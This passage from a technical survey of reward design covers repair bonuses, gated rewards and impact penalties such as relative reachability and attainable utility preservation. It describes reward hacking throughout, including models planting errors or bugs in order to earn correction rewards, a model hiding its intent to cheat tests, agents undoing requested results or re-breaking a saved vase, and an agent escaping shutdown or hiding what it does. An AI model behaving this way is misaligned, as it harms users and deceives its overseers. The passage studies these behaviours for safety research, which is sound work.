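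They also checked whether the model simply copied the challenger. The final answer repeated the challenger's 69% of the time when only the first answer earned reward, and 39% to 42% of the time when a correct ruling also earned reward. They counted answers that the checking program could not read, since an unreadable answer would be an easy way to plant an error. Under their reward, an unreadable first answer or ruling scores −0.75 and cancels every other reward. Such failures stayed below 2% in all but one of the versions they trained.

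A model that refused every correction would pass all these checks, as Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge, and their training did push the model somewhat in that direction. When a challenge was wrong, the trained Qwen3-8B kept its correct answer 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. But when the challenge was right and the model's own answer was wrong, it ended up with the correct answer only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. Such training might have helped the agents that Mao and colleagues talked into destroying good work, but it could also make an agent slower to fix real faults. The balance can be adjusted by changing the penalty for rejecting a correct challenge. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 made the model accept 6.5 percentage points more of the correct challenges and keep 5.3 points fewer of its correct answers.

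SCoRe, which Abbasloo and Cheng also ran on their own data with α set to 10, was the exception on unreadable answers. On Qwen3-8B its first answers were as good as those of the other trained versions, but on Gemma-2 9B they averaged 32.9%, against about 37% for the others. Planted errors would produce a gap like this, but Abbasloo and Cheng do not attribute it to them. Other possible explanations are that SCoRe gives the first answer no reward during the first half of training, that its three runs differed widely, and that about 5% of its first answers on Gemma were unreadable during training. The paper describes the rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns", so it is unclear whether the bonus counted towards the first answer.

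### Making extra rewards depend on correctness

A bonus for repair, like many extra rewards, can pull a model away from its task. A common remedy is to *gate* these rewards, giving them only if the model's answer is right.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes a small model trained to answer questions by searching for information. The reward added points for correct answers and for basing answers on the retrieved text, and subtracted points for wasteful or malformed searches. By step 1,000 of training, the model had learned to earn points for appearing diligent, and its reward had climbed to about 0.50. But the share of its answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%.

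Verma then changed the formula to

reward = F + F·σ(F) × extras

where F runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the answer overlaps with the right one, and σ(F) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The gate, F·σ(F), is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. In Verma's comparison, the ungated reward kept working but gave worse results. Verma also warns that if a model almost never gets an answer right, the gate stays shut and the extras teach it nothing.

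*VeriGate* (2026) applies a gate to mathematics, where a second model scores each step of a solution. A model trained only on the step scores produced a neatly laid out, high-scoring solution that contained a basic error. With the gate, the step scores and the correctness of the final answers rose more closely together.

Gating a repair bonus on task success prevents an agent from collecting the bonus when it fails at its task. The agent can still make errors on purpose to collect the bonus for correcting them, because its final answer is right. SCoRe's bonus is in effect already gated this way, since it is positive only if the second answer is right. Even so, a deliberate error followed by a correct answer earns 11 points in total, compared with 2 for two correct answers.

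The gate should not multiply penalties for harm. In Verma's formula it multiplies the deductions too, so a completely wrong answer loses nothing for wasteful searching. If a designer treated side effects the same way, an agent that failed at its task could break things without being penalized.

A gate also depends on the program that checks the answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when a checker that accepts some wrong answers makes reward rise while correctness falls. They also showed that the data available during training are generally not enough to detect these errors. They propose auditing some answers by other means and using the results to correct the training. For a repair bonus, this would mean inspecting a sample of the supposed repairs and of the work that preceded them.

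### A model paid to plant bugs

Some developers deliberately reward models for both breaking and repairing code, to generate practice material. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one language model play two roles in isolated copies of real software projects. In the first role, the model inserted a bug and removed or weakened the tests that would catch it. In the second, it saw the missing tests and had to make the program pass them.

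The fixer gains 1 point if all tests pass and loses 1 otherwise. The planter's reward depends on s, the fraction of attempts that fix the bug, usually out of eight. The planter loses 1 point if the bug is invalid and 0.8 if all or none of the attempts fix it. Otherwise its reward is 1 − 1.8s, which is 0.775 if one attempt in eight fixes the bug and −0.575 if seven do.

The two roles have opposed interests, although this looks like a scheme that rewards a break-and-repair cycle. The fixer averages 2s − 1 points per attempt, so for a bug that some attempts fix and others do not, the two roles together earn (1 − 1.8s) + (2s − 1) = 0.2s. An agent that collected both rewards would gain at most 0.2 points per bug. Each role also receives credit only for its own reward, as each attempt does in SCoRe.

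The training improved the model's success rate on two standard sets of real software problems by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points. The same network thus learned both to plant valid, hidden bugs and to fix bugs. It is less clear whether it learned to tailor the bugs it planted to its reward. When Wei and colleagues gave the same reward for every valid bug, regardless of difficulty, the resulting model was almost as good at fixing software. They suspect that the model could not learn enough about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number.

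A more capable planter could earn its maximum reward without teaching the fixer anything. Wei and colleagues calculate that the planter's reward is highest when about 20% of attempts fix the bug. The planter could reach that rate by making the program fail at random at a chosen frequency and scrambling the code so that the fixer cannot find the cause. They derived this possibility in theory and did not observe it. To guard against it, they advise developers not to let the planter drift far from its original instructions. An agent whose repair bonus rose with the difficulty of the repair would have a similar incentive to cause damage that only it knew how to undo.

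Later systems also use a planter. *SWE-growth* (2026), for example, updates its planter according to whether the bugs suit the model it is training. Wei and colleagues measured how well their model fixes software, so their results do not show whether a model trained this way also plants bugs during ordinary work.

### Penalties that teach concealment

A model that loses reward for its mistakes can avoid the loss by hiding them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating the tests. When they also penalized it for writing in its reasoning that it meant to cheat, it kept cheating but mostly hid its intent. They advise developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning. A penalty for harm can backfire in the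 same way if the overseer learns of the harm mainly from what the agent writes.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 by asking it, after each answer, for a confession, an account of where the answer fell short of its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for its honesty, and nothing the model admitted affected the reward for the answer. When the model had lied or left out shortcomings in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

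An agent loses nothing here by admitting harm, whereas it would still face a reduced charge under the self-reporting schemes that economists have studied. It also gains nothing by botching a task so that it can confess, because an honest report earns the same whether the work was good or bad. The 0.4 points that Abbasloo and Cheng award for a correct ruling work the same way, since the model can earn them whether the challenge is right or wrong. A repair bonus can't be neutral in this sense, because an agent must damage something before it can earn one.

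The separation limits how a developer can use confessions, because penalizing the model for harm it admits would again give it a reason not to confess. Confession training by itself therefore neither deters harm nor rewards repair, but it can alert a person or another agent that something needs repairing.

### Whether a model pursues the reward

The totals in this section show which behaviour training would strengthen, but not what a trained model is trying to achieve. Alex Turner made this distinction in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward shapes a network by reinforcing the computations that led to the reward, and that the network need not adopt reward as its goal.

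If a model never writes a deliberately wrong first answer, a badly set repair bonus cannot reinforce that behaviour, which may be why the reward that favoured planting errors had no visible effect in 150 steps. Honest mistakes, however, occur from the start. If the bonus also rewards the first answer, training can make the model careless even though it has no aim of collecting bonuses. The model would probably stay careless in use, when corrections earn no reward.

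A model that did pursue the reward for corrections would be more dangerous than one that had become careless, because it could cause kinds of damage absent from its training whenever it expected a reward for the repair. A developer could not tell which had happened from a drop in first-answer accuracy alone, but could test for it by telling the model that corrections are no longer rewarded. A careless model would keep making the mistakes, while a model pursuing the reward would have a reason to stop.

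## Why an agent may undo the result it was asked for

The initial inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be now if the agent had never acted, so a broken vase counts against the agent until the agent repairs it. The result the user wanted also counts against the agent until the agent undoes it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a magazine subscription and rewards it for doing so. Without the agent, the subscription would still be running, so the agent loses a little reward at every later step. Once it has collected its reward for cancelling, the agent can stop these losses by subscribing again, which is the unwanted kind of offsetting.

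### How the problem first came up

Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, asked how a very capable AI could do one small job, such as making up to a thousand paper clips, without transforming everything else. Armstrong proposed a penalty for any difference between the world with the AI and the world without it. To define the world without the AI, he suggested sending its program along a wire, where a rare random event could erase it. A long list of measurements, from national GDP to the ticket prices of travelling circuses, would show how far the two worlds differed.

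A reader replied with a story in which someone asks the AI whether a certain computer program ever halts, and the AI answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

Another reader objected that the penalty depends on what the AI believes, and that an AI would not normally expect a sneeze to affect the weather. That is a fair answer to the hurricane example, but it doesn't apply to effects the AI can foresee. The effect it can foresee best is usually the one its user asked for.

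Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the proposal as U = u − μR, where u is the reward for the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ, like β, sets the penalty's weight. The baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. They do not describe an AI that reverses its own success, but they saw that the penalty works against success. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and people ask a low-impact AI to aim the laser that would deflect it. The penalty stops the AI from helping, because saving the planet would make the world very different from the baseline.

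One remedy is to start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this was safe, because a single reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They also suspected that for some tasks no value of μ is safe. The mere news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy or later AI development, in which case any useful action would have a large impact.

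They preferred to exempt the wanted effect from the comparison. Suppose people want stock-market advice that will make them rich, and agree to make a public announcement a year later if the advice was good. The penalty then considers only worlds in which they make the announcement, and compares those where the AI gave the advice with those where a random message happened to work equally well. Both sets of worlds include the success, so the AI would gain nothing by undoing it. But the method requires that the success had a reasonable chance of happening without the AI. Picking the best of a thousand stocks meets this requirement because a random choice would succeed one time in a thousand, while finding a cure for cancer probably does not.

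*Low impact*, an undated Arbital page by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls this behaviour "offsetting". In its example, an AI has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The cure would lower the world's death rate, so the AI kills enough people to keep the rate where it was.

Yudkowsky also explains why it is hard to choose which consequences to exempt from an impact penalty. If a designer exempts everything that follows from the completed task, an AI that has to paint cars pink could use self-replicating machines as paint, and the penalty would ignore whatever the machines went on to consume. If the designer exempts only the acceptable consequences, somebody has to define "acceptable", which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

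Undoing a result can also do more harm than never producing it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that people make decisions that rely on a change, so an agent that reverses it long afterwards may hurt them badly. The user with the cancelled subscription may already have spent the money. The initial inaction baseline does not account for this, and the agent still has a reason to undo the change however much time has passed.

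### Relative reachability

All of these cases are thought experiments. To test whether a trained agent would behave this way, researchers needed a deviation measure that a program could calculate. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed one based on what the agent can still bring about.

It starts from the *reachability* of one state from another:

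R(x; y) = the highest average value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y is 1 if the agent is already there, about 0.97 if y is three steps away and γ is 0.99, and 0 if the agent can never get there. A designer can set this γ, which discounts reachability, separately from the γ that discounts rewards.

In the *undiscounted* form, γ is 1, so the number of steps doesn't matter. Reachability is then the highest probability the agent can achieve of ever getting to y. In a world without chance events, it is 1 if there is a route to y and 0 if there isn't.

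The simplest deviation measure based on this is how hard it has become to reach the baseline state, 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). But this *unreachability* measure can't exceed 1. Suppose an agent with no task is near two vases. If it breaks one, it can never return to the baseline, so the deviation is already 1 and breaking the other adds no further penalty.

Relative reachability avoids the ceiling by looking at every state:

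d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

|S| is the number of possible states. For each state s, the formula takes the ease with which the agent could have reached s from the baseline and subtracts the ease with which it can reach s now. If the result is negative, meaning that s has become easier to reach, the formula replaces it with zero. This step is called *truncation*, and it means that only losses count. The deviation is the average over all the states.

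The two vases give four possible states: both whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. From the baseline, the agent can reach all four. After breaking the left vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the undiscounted deviation is 0.5. After breaking both, it can no longer reach three of the four states, so the deviation rises to 0.75. The agent therefore still has a reason to spare the second vase after breaking the first.

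Krakovna and colleagues showed that this matters in a *gridworld*, a small simulated floor divided into squares. An agent had to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route left the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer route left it movable. After any push, the agent and the box could not both return to their starting places. A penalty based on whether the agent could restore the starting state therefore reached its maximum with the first push and gave the agent no reason to keep the box out of the corner. Agents with that penalty scored 35 on the hidden measure of what the designer wanted. Agents with a relative reachability penalty took the longer route and scored 43, the best possible result, for values of β between 0.05 and 2.

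### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested for offsetting in another gridworld, where a vase sits on a conveyor belt. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and the vase breaks if it falls off the end. The agent earns 50 points for saving the vase, which it does by stepping into the vase's square and pushing it off the belt. A run lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving. Because the vase would have broken by default, it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact.

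An appendix to the paper reduces the scene to three states, which makes the penalties easy to add up. The vase is on the belt, safe beside it, or broken. If the agent does nothing on the first step, the vase breaks. If the agent saves the vase, it can still break it later with one move. The vase can never return to the belt or be repaired.

Suppose γ is 0.99 for reachability, β is 3, and the agent saves the vase on the first step. The baseline is now the broken vase. The agent can reach "broken" from the baseline in no steps, so its reachability is 1. From "safe" the agent needs one step, so the reachability is 0.99. Saving the vase has therefore reduced the reachability of "broken" by 0.01. The other two states contribute nothing, because the agent could not have reached them from the baseline. The average loss over the three states is 0.0033, and multiplying by β gives a penalty of 0.01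 points per step.

If the rewards themselves are not discounted, an agent that leaves the vase safe receives this penalty 20 times and finishes with 49.80 points. An agent that breaks the vase on its second step receives it once and finishes with 49.99. An agent that never touches the vase gets 0. The best plan is therefore to save the vase, collect the 50 points and then break it. A larger task reward would not protect the vase, because the agent has already earned that reward when it decides whether to break the vase.

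Adjusting β does not help. A smaller β shrinks the difference between 49.80 and 49.99 but never reverses it. A much larger β, above 15,000 in this example, penalizes even one step of deviation so heavily that the agent leaves the vase on the belt to break. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that the safe range of β might be narrow, but here there is none, because the vase ends up broken at every value above zero.

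If breaking the vase takes effort, the problem may appear only in long tasks. Krakovna and colleagues calculated that the agent keeps the vase if the penalty for the move that breaks it is larger than the total of all the penalties still to come for leaving it intact. If the move loses the agent 1 point and each later penalty is 0.01 points, the agent leaves the vase alone when fewer than 100 steps remain and breaks it when more than 100 remain. A designer who tested this agent for 20 steps would see nothing wrong, but with the same reward function the agent would break the vase in a task of 1,000 steps.

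### Discounting and truncation

The incentive depends on whether the formula discounts reachability, and on whether it truncates, counting only losses, or takes the *absolute difference*, which also counts gains in reachability as deviation. The table shows all four combinations for the three-state example, again with β at 3.

| Deviation measure | Charge per step while the vase is safe | Total if the agent keeps it safe | Total if the agent breaks it on step 2 |
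|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated, undiscounted | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Truncated, γ = 0.99 | 0.01 | 49.80 | 49.99 |
| Absolute, undiscounted | 1 | 30 | 49 |
| Absolute, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | 29.80 | 48.99 |

Without discounting, the extra move no longer matters, so the agent can reach "broken" from "safe" just as well as from the baseline. The truncated measure therefore assigns no penalty, and the agent has nothing to offset. The totals in the top row are equal, so the agent has no reason to break the vase, though the penalty gives it no reason to protect the vase either.

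An absolute difference brings the incentive back in a stronger form. By saving the vase, the agent gains the ability to reach a state with an intact vase, which it would not have had in the baseline. The formula counts that gain as deviation and subtracts 1 point per step for it. A designer might still want absolute differences because, as Naiff and Goel note, penalizing gains as well as losses discourages an agent from amassing power.

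In the gridworld, the agents mostly behaved as expected from the calculations. Krakovna and colleagues began with a penalty modelled on Armstrong and Levinstein's, which adds up the differences in position between the actual state and the baseline. This kind of measure is symmetric, so it penalises the agent as much for preventing an accident as for causing one. Below a certain β, the agents took the vase off the belt and put it back, which the paper at that stage called "overcompensation". Above it, they ignored the vase. Agents with undiscounted relative reachability took the vase off and did not put it back. Krakovna and colleagues predicted that discounting could make these agents offset too if the task was long enough.

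The agents learned by *tabular Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each state, and corrects the estimates after every attempt. Krakovna and colleagues gave an agent a hidden score of 50 if the vase ended up intact and 0 if it broke. They averaged the results over five runs, and the agents that put the vase back scored 0.

A revised version of the paper confirmed the prediction about discounting. With the initial inaction baseline, agents using discounted relative reachability took the vase off the belt and then put it back, so a penalty meant to prevent damage led them to destroy a vase they had just earned 50 points for saving. Agents using the undiscounted, truncated measures did not put it back. Every measure based on absolute differences led to offsetting, including those that track attainable utility, which is how well the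 agent could do at various goals from its current state.

This is good evidence that an agent can discover the incentive through ordinary training, but weaker evidence about how often larger systems would. The gridworld has few states, so an agent that moves at random will sometimes put the vase back by accident and discover that the penalties stop. An agent with thousands of possible actions might never reverse its own work, in which case training would have nothing to reinforce. But an agent that plans ahead could work out the benefit without having tried it.

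The experiment also gave the agents perfect information. The program that calculated the penalty had a complete list of states, could work out how reachable each was from every other, and could simulate exactly what would have happened without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is realistic in a complex environment. They suggest calculating reachability over a sample of representative states instead, and learning from people which states matter most. A real agent would also have to estimate the baseline, and its estimates would sometimes be wrong. It would then still have an incentive to offset, but towards a state of affairs that would never have come about, such as the continuation of a subscription the user was going to cancel anyway.

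The timing of the task reward also matters. The agent received its 50 points when it rescued the vase and could not lose them afterwards. An agent rewarded for as long as the vase stayed safe would have lost further reward by breaking it.

### What the passing measure gives up

The undiscounted, truncated measure passed both the box and vase tests, but it gives the agent no incentive to repair harm. It passes the vase test because it does not count any change the agent could still reverse, and those are the changes that repair would undo.

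Suppose an agent knocks over a chair and could set it upright with one move. Under the undiscounted measure, the agent can still reach every state it could have reached from the baseline, so it receives no penalty for the fallen chair. Picking the chair up would earn no reward, and if the move takes any effort, the agent leaves the chair on the floor. The same holds for a file it has moved to the wrong folder or a vase it could mend perfectly, because the agent avoids the penalty as long as it remains able to make the repair.

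The undiscounted measure can still motivate the agent to act when a reversible change is about to cause permanent damage. For example, the agent has a reason to close an open front door if the wind coming through it will break a vase. But the measure doesn't motivate the agent to repair damage that will remain reversible.

With discounting, the agent again has an incentive to clean up. The upright chair is one move further away than it would have been, so with γ at 0.99 the agent loses 0.01 in reachability at every step until it picks the chair up. The saved vase in the three-state example produced the same loss, because the baseline state was also one move away. If the two worlds have the same number of states, the agent gains as much per step by breaking the vase it saved as by righting the chair it knocked over.

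A designer can't separate the two motives by adjusting γ or β, because raising γ towards 1 weakens both and raising β strengthens both. The formula compares two states of the world, and neither contains a record of which change the user wanted. Krakovna and colleagues responded by changing the baseline so that the agent is penalized only once for each action, which removes both motives.

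## Charging each action once, when it is taken

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty only when it acts, so it no longer loses reward for leaving a rescued vase intact.

This reverses the result of the three-state vase example, in which the agent scored more by breaking the vase it had saved. With the same discounted measure and β still at 3, the agent now loses 0.01 points once for saving the vase and finishes with 49.99 if it then does nothing. If it breaks the vase on the second step, it loses 1 more point, because the formula compares the broken vase with the safe one, and it finishes with 48.99. In the gridworld version, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the stepwise baseline left the vase safe under every deviation measure they tried.

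### Attainable utility preservation

The best-known penalty with this baseline is *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Alex Turner proposed. It measures an action's impact by how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) illustrates the idea with a factory robot. If the robot spills paint or breaks equipment, it becomes less able to pursue any goal that requires a clean floor or that equipment. If it preserves its ability to pursue many goals, it will often preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

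The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary goals*, each with its own reward function. The agent does not pursue these goals. It only estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the highest discounted total it could earn under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the differences from the no-op, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

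R is the reward for the task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty, as β did in earlier formulas. The scale is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total value the agent could attain on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Dividing the penalty by this sum makes it a proportion, so the designer can use the same λ whether the auxiliary rewards are in ones or in thousands. The designer can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action.

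In a small example, Turner used a mild action as the scale. An agent stands beside a bucket of red paint and a closet with a one-way door. It can do nothing, enter the closet, or knock over the bucket, which paints the next square. Its task is to paint that square, which is worth 1 point. Four auxiliary goals each have a weight of 1/4. The table shows 1 for a goal the agent can still achieve after the action and 0 for one it cannot.

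| Action | Square painted | Square unpainted | Agent in closet | Agent outside | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Knock over the paint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Enter the closet | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Turner set the scale at 1/2 to represent a small impact, such as that of making one paper clip. The penalty for painting then becomes 1/2, so the agent keeps 1/2 of the 1 point it earns for painting. Entering the closet earns nothing and has a scaled penalty of 1, for a total of −1. The agent therefore paints the square and then does nothing.

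### Why undoing never pays, and repair does not either

Turner proved that an agent with this penalty cannot gain by offsetting after the fact. The penalty for each action is a sum of absolute values, so it is never negative, and no later action can reduce the agent's total.

This is only part of the explanation, because the charges under the initial inaction baseline are never negative either. Under that baseline, the agent gains by breaking the vase because it would otherwise keep being charged while it stood still. Under the stepwise baseline, the formula compares doing nothing with itself, so the charge for doing nothing is zero in every state, and an agent that has finished its task has no further charges to escape.

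Charging each action once also removes the incentive to repair harm. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is an upright chair, and its attainable value is 1 when the chair is upright and 0.99 when it is one move away from upright. The agent loses 0.01 points for knocking the chair over and nothing more for leaving it there. Setting the chair upright raises the attainable value back to 1. Because the penalty is the absolute difference in value, the agent loses another 0.01 for this increase, which doubles its total charge.

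A designer could count only decreases in attainable utility, which would remove the penalty for the repair but still give the agent no reward for making it. Turner and colleagues had a reason to count increases too. An agent that has been switched off cannot achieve any goal, so escaping a shutdown raises its attainable utility for nearly all goals. If only decreases counted, the agent could escape without a penalty. Counting increases discourages it from resisting shutdown, but also penalizes it for repairs.

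The designer could also add a bonus for repair. In the chair example, ignoring discounting, the bonus would have to be above 0.01 for the agent to pick the chair up, and below 0.02 so that the agent doesn't knock it over to earn the bonus.

### The 2019 experiments

In five gridworlds, Turner and colleagues tested AUP against versions that each changed one part of its design, a method called *ablation*. In each gridworld, the agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points on a hidden score if it caused a particular side effect. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

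Each of the 30 auxiliary goals gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. None described the side effects. The agents estimated their attainable utilities over 6,000 practice runs, moving at random for the first 4,000. The main experiments used a λ of 0.67.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with the stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
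| AUP with the initial inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP counting only decreases | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP looking one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence about offsetting because those agents differed only in their baseline. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent rescued the vase, collected its point and put the vase back on the belt. This version of relative reachability failed in the same way because it used the initial inaction baseline and discounted reachability. The agent with no penalty left the vase safe, which confirms that the penalty caused the offsetting.

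The random goals worked surprisingly well, and as few as five prevented side effects. The choice of λ mattered more. Reaching the goal square ended the run and left the agent unable to achieve anything else, so the penalty equalled the whole scale and the agent's reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, no agent finished its task this way.

These tests provide little evidence about repair. None of the gridworlds contained a harm that the agent was supposed to repair, and the hidden score gave no credit for repairs, so an agent that never repaired anything could pass all five tests.

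AUP has since worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that it reduced side effects there without making agents worse at their tasks, but does not present it as a reliable way to stop agents from seeking power.

### Harm that arrives later

Charging an action when it is taken works only if the formula accounts for the action's later effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase will fall off and break two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is intact and the agent could still retrieve it, so comparing this state with the one that would have followed from doing nothing shows almost no harm. When the vase breaks, the agent is doing nothing, so the formula compares inaction with inaction and adds no charge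 for the broken vase.

The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a forecast of what will happen if the agent does nothing from a given point on. The formula compares two forecasts, one that starts with the agent's action and one that starts with the no-op. The vase breaks in the first forecast but not in the second.

The off-switch gridworld shows how much the penalty can depend on how far ahead the comparison extends. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is running, with γ at 0.996. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, and attainable utility is calculated as if it would. The one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of 1. Comparing an agent that runs forever with one that has been shut down gives a penalty of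 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. This is why the version of AUP that used the one-step comparison failed the test. The version that passed compared forecasts running to the ninth step.

A comparison at one future step misses any harm that comes later. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the whole forecast, with later steps counting for less:

rollout value = (1 − γ)(V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Vₖ is the attainable value k steps into the forecast. Suppose the only goal is an intact vase, so that Vₖ is 1 while the agent can still have one and 0 afterwards, and γ is 0.99. If the vase stays off the belt, the rollout value is 1. If the agent puts it on the belt, V₀ and V₁ are 1 and the rest are 0, so the rollout value is 0.01 × 1.99, or about 0.02. The agent is charged the difference, 0.98, which is nearly as much as for smashing the vase at once. If the vase would break after 100 steps, the charge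 is only 0.37, so the formula still charges less for slow harm than for quick harm.

With rollouts, it matters more that the agent gets no points back. Suppose the agent has put the vase on the belt and could take it off at the next step. It has already lost 0.98 points for a breakage that has not happened. If only decreases count, taking the vase off brings no further penalty but does not restore any of the 0.98. If increases count too, saving the vase changes the forecast as much as endangering it did, so the agent loses another 0.99 and would score higher by letting the vase fall.

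The forecast also needs a sensible definition of inaction. If an agent is driving a car and doing nothing would cause a crash, the agent isn't charged for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have ruined them anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline in which the car follows the road, but such a default is hard to define for tasks in general.

### Offsetting in advance

Turner's proof covers charges the agent has already incurred. The agent may still reduce future charges by preparing for them, which Turner called *ex ante* offsetting. For example, people might react drastically to what the agent plans to do, and their reaction would count as part of the agent's impact. The agent can accept the charge or first try to soften the reaction, perhaps by hiding what it is doing.

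One critic found a way to exploit the inaction rollouts. The agent builds a device that watches it and undoes all its effects as soon as it stops acting. Each rollout forecasts what would happen if the agent stopped acting, so in every forecast the device cleans up and little has changed. But the real agent keeps working, so the device never runs. The agent would be charged less because of a repair that happens only in forecasts. Turner replied that building the device would use resources and so incur charges. The critic answered that a capable agent might only need to copy itself and give the copy a different goal.

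Turner's main defence was a further rule called *intent verification*. Each action must leave the agent better able to achieve its task than doing nothing would. Otherwise the rule charges the agent 1.01, which is more than it could gain from the task, worth at most 1. A clean-up device does not help an agent make paper clips, so building one would fail the check.

The rule usually forbids honest repair too. Suppose an agent knocks over a chair on its way to fetch coffee. Setting the chair upright brings the agent no closer to delivering the coffee than standing still does, so the rule forbids it. The agent may pick up the chair if the chair blocks its way to the coffee machine. If it expects people to shut it down for leaving a mess, it may also pick up the chair so that it can still deliver the coffee, but it may hide the chair for the same reason.

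A designer could avoid this by making repair part of the task. Setting the chair upright would then count as progress, but so would knocking it over, since a fallen chair gives the agent a chance to earn the repair reward. Intent verification would therefore allow the agent both to break things and to repair them, and only the ordinary charges would discourage this cycle.

The rule may also block useful work. Suppose a paper clip takes five actions to make. The check measures how well the agent could do if it pursued paper clips by the best available means from then on. If the best means is to seize a factory first, the agent would abandon the unfinished clip, so the first of the five actions does not help and fails the check. Turner accepted that the rule would forbid some harmless actions and left open how to relax it. The 2019 experiments did not include intent verification, so the only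 support for it is argument.

### An incentive for the agent to restrict itself

Stuart Armstrong objected that agents with the stepwise baseline are inconsistent over time, because they will give up reward now to limit what they can do later. In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward for standing on a blue button, and its only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red one. Each step toward or away from the red button changes the robot's attainable utility and incurs a charge. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three squares of the red one. A detour takes 46 steps but stays at least seven squares away.

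Armstrong then lets the robot block itself from moving south for a number of turns. This delays the earliest it could reach the red button, so the robot is penalized once. It can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalties, because its steps no longer affect when it could reach the red one. This plan scores higher than either route, even though the robot had no reason to go to the red button.

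One reply was that the problem arises only because the formal description of the environment leaves out the block. If the description of each state includes whether the robot can move south, the penalty becomes part of an ordinary reward function, and agents that maximize such functions are normally consistent. Armstrong reached a similar result but was not much reassured, because the robot would still put itself into a state where it could not move south. Another reply was that self-restriction can be good, for instance if an agent gains only the narrow abilities its task requires and avoids gaining power in general.

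The incentive comes from measuring impact by what the agent is able to do, because the agent can then lower the measure by changing its abilities. Armstrong also concluded that the stepwise baseline was not the cause. The same incentive can arise with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, so a designer cannot avoid it by going back to one of those.

An agent may give up abilities it would need to repair harm. For example, if it revokes its own access to a database so that its later actions have less effect on what it could do there, it cannot restore a record it has already corrupted.

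### Adjusting the penalty during use

AUP leaves the designer to choose λ, and a value that suits one situation may be wrong for the next. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent is working. They also replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's score for that action and its score for a safe default. The agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ times the penalty. After each action, the system updates λ:

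new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

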